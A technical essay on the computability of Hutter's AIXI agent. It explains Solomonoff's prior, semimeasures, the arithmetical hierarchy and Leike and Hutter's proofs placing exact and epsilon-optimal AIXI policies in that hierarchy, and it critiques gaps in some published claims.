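# The computability of AIXI, and what guarantees about its approximations can mean

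## What is AIXI, and what does it mean to compute or approximate something?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an environment about which it knows almost nothing at the start. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and worked out the theory in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The definition combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method for predicting sequences with the rule from decision theory of taking the action with the highest expected payoff. It fits on one line, but it is not an algorithm, and no program can carry it out. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe AIXI as a notion of optimality, like the minimax principle in statistics. It defines what the best behaviour would be if computation were unlimited.

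### The agent and its environment

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

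A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. Both may depend on the whole past. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and much of it also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. The theory of AIXI drops both assumptions, so its environments may contain traps, from which the agent cannot recover. It still assumes that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program that plays Go but, as Leike concedes, often false of real machines, which are part of the world they act on.

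Rewards added up over an endless future may come to infinity. The theory therefore multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γₜ, and requires that all the discounts together have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γₜ = γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight, and a planner that ignores everything later loses at most a hundredth of the value. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the total remaining discount so that it lies between 0 and 1:

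$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a summable discount, an optimal policy always exists. Without discounting, one may not exist, as an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows. Suppose that the agent earns a reward only the first time it presses a button, and that the reward is 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Waiting one more step always earns more than pressing now, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

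### The universal mixture

If the agent knew the true environment, written μ, it would only have to plan. It does not know μ, so it needs a set of hypotheses, and AIXI uses every computer program as one. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given a program and the agent's actions, U outputs percepts, so each program is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to whatever the agent might do.

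The hypotheses do not count equally. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight: a ten-bit program weighs 1/1024 and a thirteen-bit program an eighth of that. This is Ockham's razor in numbers, and the particular numbers come from Solomonoff. Feed U a stream of fair coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one given program of ℓ bits is exactly its weight. Solomonoff's prior M assigns to a string x the probability that the output of U begins with x:

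$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where |p| is the length of p in bits. M is for pure prediction, with nobody acting on the source of the data. The universal mixture ξ is its counterpart for an agent, with the actions as a second input to the machine:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-|p|}.$$

One can also write ξ as a sum over environments, Σ w(ν)·ν, and Leike treats the two forms as equivalent. The prior weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)) up to a constant factor, where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The second form makes it easier to see that the mixture includes random environments even though every program is deterministic. A program can consist of a short description of a random environment followed by bits that serve as that environment's coin flips.

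AIXI learns only by Bayes' rule. After a history, the weight of each environment is its old weight times the probability it gave to the percepts that occurred, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether each reward is 0 or 1 in one environment, which has weight 1/32. A second environment always gives a reward of 1, takes three more bits to describe, and has weight 1/256. Before any data, the coin environment is eight times as credible as the second. Each reward of 1 halves that ratio, so the two are equally credible after three such rewards, and the second is 128 times as credible after ten. A single reward of 0 would permanently reduce the second environment's weight to 0.

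Veness and colleagues address how much data this takes in general by adapting a proof of Hutter's that bounds the total prediction error. For a computable environment μ, the expected squared differences between the probabilities under ξ and the true ones add up to at most K(μ)·ln 2, however long the agent runs. For a world whose shortest description has 1,000 bits, that is about 693. The sum can stay below this limit forever only if the differences shrink toward zero, so the predictions become accurate.

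They become accurate along the path the agent takes. Leike notes that the agent learns the value of its own policy but does not necessarily learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The rule for choosing an action

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under ξ. In the form that Veness and colleagues give, with no discount and a planning horizon of m further steps, the action at step t is

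$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost sum adds the weights of all programs q, each of length ℓ(q), that reproduce the history so far and then produce one particular future. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. To the left, sums over percepts, which the agent does not control, alternate with maxima over the actions it chooses. Each maximum is inside the sums over earlier percepts, so a later action may depend on what the agent will have seen by then. The outermost "arg max" returns the action with the highest total. The discounted version multiplies each reward by its discount and lets the horizon grow without limit.

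The rule has no separate term that rewards exploration, so AIXI values information only to the extent that it expects the information to increase its total reward. It still explores sometimes, because an action that would distinguish between two promising programs lets it choose better actions later. The later maxima in the rule include those better choices, which raises the informative action's expected total.

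AIXI is hard to compute for two different reasons. First, the planning part grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and four percepts, there are eight possible continuations per step and about 10¹⁸ over twenty steps, which is finite but far too many to compute in practice. Second, the sum over programs has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs run forever without producing what the formula asks for, so adding hardware cannot solve the problem.

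*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. It does not get the highest reward in every environment. The prior depends on the choice of U. This choice has little effect on prediction, since changing the machine changes K by at most a constant and so adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike found no such bound for an agent that acts. For some choices of U, AIXI will follow an arbitrary computable policy for as long as that policy keeps its expected rewards above a small threshold. A theorem about AIXI may therefore hold for every universal machine or only for suitable ones.

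### Programs that stop printing

A program may print five percepts and then loop forever. It then assigns no probability to any sixth percept, so the probabilities of the history's possible continuations add up to less than the probability of the history itself. A function that loses probability in this way is a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa), where the sum runs over all symbols a that might follow the string x. In a true probability measure, the two sides are equal and the empty string has probability 1. Wyeth and Hutter give a simple example over the symbols 0 and 1. The empty string has probability 1, the strings "0" and "1" have probability 1/4 each, and after that each string's probability is split evenly between its two continuations. Half of the total probability is lost before the first symbol, and none is lost later.

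Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can tell which programs compute true measures, so anyone who wants to list the hypotheses has to include programs that don't.

The missing probability is commonly interpreted as the chance of death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for instance, interprets an environment with missing probability as a world that may end, and a policy with missing probability as an agent that may at some point fail to act and cease to exist. This interpretation affects behaviour. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples (with the rewards halved here to fit the scale from 0 to 1), a cautious action gives a reward of 1/2 every time, while a greedy one gives a reward of 1, but each time there is an even chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the cautious action has a value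 of 1/2, and always taking the greedy one has a value of 1/3.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match any real chance of dying. They propose to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and to evaluate policies by the worst continuation compatible with that ignorance. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so every policy has the same value as it would if the missing probability were the chance of dying. The two interpretations therefore lead to the same choices in the standard setting. They would no longer be equivalent if rewards could be negative, because the agent could then prefer death to continued negative rewards.

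### Degrees of incomputability

A program halts if it eventually finishes. The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. If a program H always answered correctly, one could write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "halts" and halting if H returns "runs forever". H would then be wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

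Half of the problem remains easy. If a program does halt, anyone can find this out by running it long enough. The arithmetical hierarchy turns this kind of observation into a scale. One writes a question as a chain of quantifiers, "there is" and "for all", in front of a test that a computer can carry out, and counts how often the quantifiers alternate. "Program p halts" becomes "there is a number k such that p has halted after k steps". That is one "there is", so the question belongs to the level Σ⁰₁. Its negation begins with "for all" and belongs to Π⁰₁. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use this scale to measure AIXI. The levels that matter for it look like this, with standard textbook problems as examples:

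| Level | Form of the question | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ | a computable test | Does p halt within 1,000 steps? | decide it |
| Σ⁰₁ | there is k | Does p halt? | confirm a yes |
| Π⁰₁ | for all k | Does p run for ever? | confirm a no |
| Δ⁰₂ | expressible both as Σ⁰₂ and as Π⁰₂ | Does p halt while q runs for ever? | converge to the answer |
| Σ⁰₂ | there is j, for all k | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? | in general, not even converge |
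| Π⁰₂ | for all j, there is k | Does p go on printing for ever? | in general, not even converge |
| Σ⁰₃ | there is i, for all j, there is k | Does p halt on all but finitely many inputs? | in general, not even converge |

Each Δ level contains the questions that belong to both the Σ and the Π level of the same number, and the levels continue upwards without end. They can also be described using oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem could confirm a yes answer to any Σ⁰₂ question, just as an ordinary machine can for any Σ⁰₁ question.

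As in the Π⁰₂ example, a program must keep printing forever, whatever the actions, to count as a proper environment. The condition we would like to use to filter the hypotheses is therefore also Π⁰₂, and takes two quantifiers to state.

The hierarchy also covers real-valued functions, which AIXI needs because its probabilities and values are real numbers. A function is computable if a program can return its value to any requested precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and converge to the value from below. It is limit computable, the real-valued version of Δ⁰₂, if the estimates converge to the value but may rise and fall along the way. To place a function f in the hierarchy, Leike and Hutter ask whether f(x) exceeds a given rational number q. For a lower semicomputable function this is a Σ⁰₁ question, because f(x) exceeds q exactly when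 some estimate does.

Solomonoff's M is the standard example of a function that can be approximated only from below. An algorithm can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a little at a time, and adding each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But we can't tell how much it will still grow, because a short program, which has a large weight, may print x only after a trillion steps. So the total is always a certified lower bound on M(x), but there is no certified upper bound.

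Prediction requires the probability that y follows once x has occurred, which is M(xy) divided by M(x). The estimates of M(xy) and M(x) only increase as the computation runs, but their quotient can rise or fall. Suppose they are currently 1/16 and 1/8, giving a quotient of 1/2. If a three-bit program then prints x followed by something other than y, the estimate of M(x) rises to 1/4 and the quotient falls to 1/4. If another three-bit program then prints x followed by y, both estimates grow by 1/8 and the quotient returns to 1/2. The quotient eventually settles. Leike and Hutter confirm that the conditional probability is limit computable but, in general, not semicomputable from below or above.

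They also classify a version of M that leaves out all programs that eventually stop printing. For some universal machines, this version is in Π⁰₂ but not in Δ⁰₂, so no program's estimates converge to it. Keeping these defective hypotheses in the prior allows a program to approximate it.

### Convergence without notice

A program's answers can converge to the truth even when no method can calculate how long that will take. The halting problem provides an example. For a program p and a number k, let the answer be 1 if p has halted within k steps and 0 if it has not. A computer can find this answer by running p for k steps. As k grows, the answer for a given p changes at most once, from 0 to 1, so it converges to the correct verdict on whether p halts. But no method can calculate, from p, a number of steps after which the answer will never change. If one could, we could run p for that many steps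 and learn from the answer whether p halts, which would solve the halting problem.

A program can search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the answer 0, meaning that the program never halts, is correct from the start and remains correct. Running the program never establishes this, because a permanent 0 looks the same as one that will later change.

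Leike and Hutter call a program that converges in this way an anytime algorithm. A user can stop it at any time and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary machine could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Hutter's original infinite-horizon AIXI is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines, but an almost-optimal agent with a differently defined value is.

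Limit computability is a weak assurance. A machine whose choices will be right from some unknown moment onwards may still be wrong when someone uses it, and limit computability provides no information about how wrong. The working agent that Veness and colleagues built does not follow such a procedure. They replaced ξ with a mixture over a much smaller class of models, and the exhaustive search through futures with a sample of them, so more computing time brings their agent closer to the best plan for the smaller mixture, not to AIXI. People call both the limit procedure and this agent approximations of AIXI, although they are related to it in quite different ways. The proofs are mostly about AIXI or its close relatives, and concern what such an agent would learn, how much reward it would collect, and which disasters it would avoid. If a theorem holds for an agent that no machine can run,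 what follows for a machine that imitates it?

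## How far is AIXI from being computable?

No program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. They suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy, and use it to build an environment in which AIXI would violate its own definition.

### An environment that rewards deviation

Let P be the supposed program, which returns AIXI's next action after any history. The environment μ runs P at every step and compares its output with the agent's action. As long as the two agree, μ gives a reward of 0. From the first disagreement onwards, it gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Since P is a program, μ is computable, so the universal mixture ξ gives it a positive prior weight w(μ).

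AIXI always agrees with P, so it would earn 0 forever in μ. Hutter had already proved that the value a Bayesian agent expects under ξ converges to the true value of its own policy. Here the true value is 0, so the value AIXI expects must eventually drop below w(μ).

Now consider what AIXI would expect at that time from taking a different action. In μ, the deviation earns 1 forever, which is a value of 1. The current weight of μ is w(μ), times the probability that μ gave to the percepts so far, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. The environment μ is deterministic and every percept has been as it predicts, so the first of these probabilities is 1. The second is at most 1. The weight of μ is therefore still at least w(μ), and since no other environment can contribute a negative amount,

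$$V_{\xi}^{\text{deviate}}(h)\;\ge\;w(\mu)\cdot 1\;>\;V_{\xi}^{*}(h).$$

But no policy can exceed V*, the value of the best policy, so P cannot exist. For example, if P existed and w(μ) were one in a million, AIXI's expected reward would be less than a millionth of the maximum, even though an action worth at least a millionth of the maximum was available.

The proof works for any universal machine, because it requires only that every computable environment have a positive weight. It also implies that the mixture does not contain the same environment built from the real AIXI, since including it would lead to the same contradiction. The proof depends on exact optimality, because a policy allowed to fall short of the best value by more than w(μ) could keep earning 0 in μ without contradiction.

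### The levels of Solomonoff's prior

The argument adapts an older one about prediction. If Solomonoff's prior M were computable, a program could print a sequence that M always predicts badly. At each step, the program would print 0 if M gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. M would then give each printed symbol a probability of at most 1/2, and the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2^(−t). But this program is one of the hypotheses in M, so the probability M gives those t symbols can't be less than the program's weight. For large enough t, 2^(−t) is smaller than that weight, which is a contradiction, so M is not computable.

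So M is not computable, although a program can approach it from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places M and three variants of it in the arithmetical hierarchy. The normalised prior M_norm rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1. For example, if M gives a string probability 0.5 and its two one-symbol continuations 0.3 and 0.1, then M predicts the two symbols with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, while M_norm predicts them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The measure mixture M̄ leaves out every program that eventually stops printing, and M̄_norm is M̄ multiplied by a constant so that its total probability is 1.

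| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂ |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ |
| M̄ | Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃ |
| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₃ |

No entry can be improved to a lower level, though for M̄ and M̄_norm Leike and Hutter show this only for a universal machine they constructed for the purpose. Their construction shows why excluding programs that halt makes the prior harder to compute. A Π⁰₂ question about a number n has the form "for all k, is there an i that passes a given test?". For any such question, a program can print n + 1 ones and a zero, then search for an i that passes the test for k = 0, print another zero when it finds it, and repeat for k = 1, 2, and so on. The program prints forever if and only if the answer is yes. The constructed machine gives this program a code of n + 2 bits, so a yes answer adds 2^(−n−2) to the M̄-probability of the string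 of n + 1 ones and a zero.

Other programs also contribute to that probability. To cancel their contributions, Leike and Hutter's machine runs every ordinary program in two versions, one with all its output bits flipped. These programs then contribute equally to the string and to its flipped version of n + 1 zeros and a one, so the difference between the two probabilities is 2^(−n−2) for a yes and 0 for a no. If a program's estimates converged to M̄, they would also converge to the answer to every Π⁰₂ question, which is impossible.

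### From values to actions

The universal mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, like M, and AIXI's best value after a history is a quotient of two quantities built from it:

$$V_{\xi}^{*}(h)=\frac{\lim_{m\to\infty}\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\,\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})}{\Gamma_t\;\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The numerator weights each future reward by the probability of reaching it. Because rewards are never negative, better estimates of ξ and a longer horizon m can only raise the estimate of the numerator, so a program can approximate it from below. A program can approximate the denominator from below too. Estimates of the quotient can rise and fall, but they converge to V*. Like the conditional probabilities of M, V* is therefore limit computable, which puts it at level Δ⁰₂.

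AIXI must then pick the action with the highest value, and exact ties make this harder than estimating the values. Suppose the values of actions α and β are 0.7 and 0.6. Once all estimates are within 0.04 of the true values, a program that picks the higher estimate will always pick α. If both values are exactly 0.7, the estimates may be 0.701 and 0.699 at one stage and reversed at the next, and the program's choice may switch forever. Either action would be optimal, but a program that keeps switching has not converged to a policy.

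In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), the journal version of their two 2015 papers, Leike and Hutter again break ties with a fixed order of preference among the actions. If α comes first in the order, the agent takes β only when β is strictly better. Whether β is strictly better is a Σ⁰₂ question, because it is equivalent to whether there is a rational number that V*(hβ) exceeds and V*(hα) does not. The agent takes α when α is at least as good, which is a Π⁰₂ question. The complete rule combines both kinds of question and is in Δ⁰₃. In general, if the optimal value is at level Δ⁰ₙ, some optimal policy is at Δ⁰ₙ₊₁. So AIXI is at most at Δ⁰₃, which means that a machine with an oracle for the halting problem could converge to its actions.

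Ties can make it impossible to compute optimal actions even when the agent knows its environment, if that environment is computable and never ends. Suppose the agent receives a program p from the environment and must choose between two bets. Bet α gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Bet β gives the same reward with the same probability if p runs forever. If p halts after k steps, the probability for β is higher by 2^(−k−1) if p has printed "yes", and lower by the same amount otherwise. A computer can calculate this probability to any precision by running p for long enough, but no program can choose an optimal bet for every p. If such a program existed, we could write a program D that runs it on D's own code, then prints "no" if it chooses β and "yes" if it chooses α. D halts in both cases, and the chosen bet is always the worse one. This argument works for any way of breaking ties,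 because the two bets for D are never tied.

The agent in this example can still converge to an optimal choice. Leike and Hutter show that values in a known computable environment are computable, because a planner can ignore everything beyond a far enough horizon. They also show that breaking ties raises the policy one level, from computable to Δ⁰₂.

### Two ways to add up rewards

The value function V counts every reward that the agent receives. Hutter's 2005 book defines the infinite-horizon value differently. It takes the total reward up to a horizon m, weighs it by the probability that the history lasts until m, and lets m grow:

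$$W_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\;\sum_{e_t,\ldots,e_m}\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m}{\Gamma_t}\;\nu(e_t\ldots e_m\,|\,h,\;a_t\ldots a_m)$$

Leike and Hutter call W the iterative value. They call V the recursive value because it can be written as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows. (These letters follow the journal version; *On the Computability of AIXI* swaps them.) The two values are equal in any environment certain to continue forever. In an environment that may end, W counts only the rewards in futures that never end, so an agent that maximises W plans as if it were sure to survive.

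In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent has two actions at the first step. Action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment. Action β gives a small reward ε, followed by rewards of 0 forever. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ε = 0.01, the recursive values are 0.5 for α and 0.005 for β. The iterative value of β is also 0.005, but that of α is 0 because no history that starts with α lasts until step two. The iterative agent therefore takes β and gets a hundredth of the reward it would have got from α. Since ε can be as small as we like, the agent can lose almost all of the available reward.

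Leike and Hutter describe W as the more obvious definition, since it extends the minimax search used for two-player games to environments with chance. The definition causes problems only because AIXI's hypotheses can stop producing percepts.

It also makes the value harder to compute. As the horizon grows, the estimate of W rises with each new reward and falls whenever some probability is lost, so a high estimate at one horizon may not hold at later ones. W is below q exactly when there is a horizon after which every estimate stays below some number less than q, and stating this condition takes two quantifiers. W is therefore at level Π⁰₂, whereas V is at Δ⁰₂. Breaking ties adds a level, so iterative AIXI has an upper bound of Δ⁰₄, one level above the bound for recursive AIXI.

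The 2015 proof of the level of W has a slip, which Leike's thesis repeats. It treats "W exceeds q" as equivalent to "the estimates exceed q at arbitrarily late horizons". If the estimates are 1/2 + 2^(−m), they exceed 1/2 at every horizon, but their limit is 1/2. The journal version uses the condition "W is below q" instead, and the levels in its tables are unchanged.

The two values differ, for example, in an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step, but before each reward searches for the next symbol that some program prints, and stops forever if there is none. Finding the iterative value requires knowing whether the program prints forever, which is the standard Π⁰₂ question. If the program prints exactly nine symbols, the iterative value is 0, while the recursive value, with the same discounts as before, is 1 − 2^(−9), or about 0.998. If the program prints forever, the recursive value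 is 1. The later the program stops, the less stopping lowers the recursive value, which is why an algorithm can converge to that value.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The two values differ only where probability is missing, so the result depends on how the missing probability is interpreted. Wyeth and Hutter interpret it as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. To make this precise, they replace a semimeasure with the set of all probability measures that distribute its missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which generalises the expected value to probabilities that are not additive. For these semimeasures, the integral equals the policy's lowest expected payoff under any measure in the set.

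Wyeth and Hutter prove that the result is the recursive value V if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. This is another justification for V, besides its lower level and the fact that it maximises expected reward in the usual sense.

Without the condition that 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations can recommend opposite policies. In their example, a cautious action gives a reward of 1/2, and a greedy one gives 1 but may end the environment first. If the missing probability is death, caution is better, with a value of 1/2 against 1/3 for always being greedy. If it is ignorance, and 1/2 and 1 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation gives 1/2 at every step. Always being greedy then has a value of 2/3, which makes it the better policy.

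Wyeth and Hutter also generalise AIXI to payoffs other than a discounted sum of rewards. If the payoff is a continuous, non-negative function of the infinite history and a program can approach it from below, then under the ignorance reading a program can also approach its best expected value from below, which is a stronger property than limit computability. Under the death reading, this property can fail when rewards may be negative. For instance, if every reward is turned into a penalty of the same size, a program can in general approach the value only from above.

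The improvement does not lower the level of AIXI itself. Leike and Hutter's result about almost-optimal policies needs only limit-computable values, and Wyeth and Hutter note that better values do not directly strengthen it. Bayesian updating divides by the probability of the history, and the resulting values often can't be approximated from below. Wyeth and Hutter can avoid this division because a policy that maximises the value from the start remains optimal later, except after histories of probability zero. But even without the division, an agent choosing between two actions has to compare two numbers that it can only approximate from below. The lower approximation may later equal or exceed the other, so deciding which number is larger still takes two quantifiers.

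### How to prove that a policy is hard to compute

An upper bound shows that some procedure is enough to determine a policy. Proving that the policy is hard for a level of the arithmetical hierarchy shows that no much simpler procedure would be enough. A policy is Π⁰₂-hard if a program can translate every Π⁰₂ question into a history after which the policy's action gives the answer. No program's guesses can converge to the right answer for every Π⁰₂ question, so no program's guesses can converge to a Π⁰₂-hard policy.

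Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν in which the optimal policy is Π⁰₂-hard. Coin flips first choose a number n, and the observations tell the agent which number it is. The agent then chooses between two actions. Action β pays 1 forever. What α pays depends on a second number i, which the agent does not know and which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the agent takes α, the environment runs program number n and waits until it has printed i symbols. If that happens, α also pays 1 forever, and if not, nothing more ever arrives. (Their proof covers any Π⁰₂ question, and "Does program n print forever?" stands in for all of them here.)

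If program n prints exactly three symbols, α gives a reward only when i is 1, 2 or 3, so α is worth 7/8 as much as β. If it prints thirty, α falls short by less than a billionth. α and β are worth the same only if the program prints forever. An agent that prefers α in a tie therefore takes α exactly when program n prints forever, so anyone who could compute its policy could determine, for every n, whether program n prints forever.

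The proof depends on the agent's preference for α. The policy that always takes β is also optimal in ν and is trivial to compute, so the theorem applies only to the optimal policy that a preference for α selects. The Σ⁰₃-hardness proof for the iterative value has the same limitation. There, α always gives reward 0 and β gives a reward only if a particular search succeeds forever, so always taking β is again optimal.

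AIXI plans with the mixture ξ, so hardness results for a specially built environment do not automatically apply to it. Leike and Hutter therefore build a new mixture, ½ν + ⅛ξ, in which the special environment ν has four times the weight of ξ. The new mixture is still universal because it gives every environment a positive weight. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until a certain signal appears, so the agent cannot tell the two apart before then. After the signal, action α gives reward 1/2 forever, and action β gives reward 1 for as long as a sequence of searches keeps succeeding. Under the iterative value, β is worth 1 if the searches succeed forever and 0 otherwise, so the better action in ν always leads by 1/2. The ξ part cannot reverse a lead of this size, and the values of the two actions in the new mixture differ by at least 1/8. The proof does not depend on ties, and it applies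 even to policies that come within 1/9 of the best iterative value.

The method fails for results that depend on ties. If two actions are exactly tied in ν, the ξ part of the mixture may favour either one by a small unknown amount, so we cannot infer the answer to the question encoded in ν from the agent's choice. This is why the Π⁰₂-hardness of the optimal policy in ν does not carry over to recursive AIXI.

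### Is AIXI limit computable?

The following table lists the bounds for exactly optimal policies with an infinite discounted horizon. They agree with the tables in the journal version and in Leike's thesis, except that those tables give no lower bound for a known computable environment. The lower bound listed here for that case comes from the example of the two bets.

| Agent | Value | Upper bound | Lower bound |
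|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal in a known computable environment | both values agree | Δ⁰₂ | not computable, for some environments |
| Optimal in a known semicomputable environment | recursive | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard, for one constructed environment and a fixed order of preference in ties |
| Optimal in a known semicomputable environment | iterative | Δ⁰₄ | Σ⁰₃-hard, with the same restrictions |
| AIXI | recursive | Δ⁰₃ | not computable, for every universal machine; Σ⁰₁-hard, for one constructed machine |
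| AIXI | iterative | Δ⁰₄ | not computable, for every universal machine; Π⁰₂-hard, for one constructed mixture |

Leike and Hutter write in the abstracts of *On the Computability of AIXI* and its journal version that AIXI is not limit computable. Only the last row of the table supports this. They prove that the policy is Π⁰₂-hard, and therefore not limit computable, when AIXI uses Hutter's original iterative value, an infinite discounted horizon, and a universal mixture built for the proof. For other universal machines, they show only that iterative AIXI is not computable.

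The journal version, however, defines AIXI by the recursive value, and the claim that this agent is not limit computable remains unproved. The lower bound is Σ⁰₁-hardness, which doesn't rule out limit computability, since the halting problem is both Σ⁰₁-hard and limit computable. The exact policy could therefore be anywhere from Δ⁰₂ to Δ⁰₃. In their introduction, Leike and Hutter say that AIXI is not limit computable because ties are hard to detect, but this only explains why their procedure for finding the policy needs the extra level. They don't show that every other procedure would need it, or that AIXI ever faces an exact tie. If for some universal machine the best two actions never tied after any history, picking the action with the higher estimate would converge, and recursive AIXI for that machine would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter are more careful in their closing discussion,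 where they say they have shown limit computability only for an approximation within ε.

The claim is also unproved for an agent with a finite lifetime m and no discounting. For any single m, the optimal policy covers finitely many histories, so it is a finite table that some program prints, though possibly nobody can tell which one. Leike and Hutter therefore classify the function that takes m and returns the policy. With either value function, the upper bound for AIXI is Δ⁰₃ and the lower bound is Σ⁰₁-hardness, the same gap as for recursive AIXI.

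These results also depend on how one defines an environment. Leike and Hutter require a program that approaches the probability of a whole sequence of percepts from below. One could instead require a program that approaches the probability of the next percept, given the history. Leike points out that this doesn't change the bounds for a known environment, but that the mixture over all such environments is no longer lower semicomputable. The Δ⁰₃ bound for AIXI relies on that property, so it would need a new proof.

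## What is gained by settling for an almost-optimal policy?

Exact ties are the reason that Leike and Hutter's procedure for AIXI needs an extra level of the hierarchy, yet a tie is the one case where the choice doesn't matter to the agent. Leike and Hutter therefore relax the goal. They call a policy π ε-optimal in an environment ν if

$$V_{\nu}^{*}(h)-V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h)<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every history }h.$$

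For AIXI, ν is the universal mixture ξ, so the policy comes close to the best expected reward under the prior. "Every history" includes histories that π would never produce because they contain actions it would not take.

### Rounding the values

The proof replaces each action's exact value with a nearby point on a grid with spacing ε/2. The policy then takes the action with the highest grid value and breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. A program can detect these ties because the grid values are fractions, which it can compare exactly.

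The grid values also have to stop changing, and a program can ensure this by keeping each one until the estimate is far enough away from it. Suppose ε = 0.08, the grid points are 0, 0.04, 0.08 and so on, and an action's true value is 0.7. An estimate of 0.701 rounds to 0.72. The next estimate, 0.699, is slightly closer to 0.68, but the program keeps 0.72 until an estimate is more than 0.03 away from it. Once the estimates vary by less than 0.005, the grid value can change at most once more. The program's choice of action therefore converges, even if two actions are exactly tied.

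If the optimal value is at level Δ⁰ₙ, some ε-optimal policy is also at Δ⁰ₙ. The bound for an exactly optimal policy is one level higher, at Δ⁰ₙ₊₁.

The printed proof has a gap because it bounds only the loss from a single choice, and these losses add up. Suppose γ = 0.99 and, at every step, action β gives a reward of 0.99 and action α gives none. Taking β forever has a value of 0.99. Taking α once and β ever after has a value of 0.9801. With ε = 0.04, the grid spacing is 0.02, and Leike and Hutter's rule rounds both values to 0.98. If ties are broken in favor of α, the agent takes α. The next step presents the same choice, so the agent takes α forever and gets no reward. Its loss is 0.99, although the theorem guarantees a loss of less than 0.04. This can be fixed by reducing the tolerance over time, for example to ε/2 for the first choice, ε/4 for the second, and so on. The total loss then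 stays below ε, and the theorem holds.

These are the resulting upper bounds:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in a known computable environment that never ends | Δ⁰₂ | computable |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| AIXI with the iterative value | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |

The two bets from the previous section illustrate the first row. They differ in value by 2^(−k−1) if the program p halts after k steps, and no program can always choose the better one. An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.001 needs to run p for at most nine steps. If p is still running then, the bets differ by at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, so either is acceptable.

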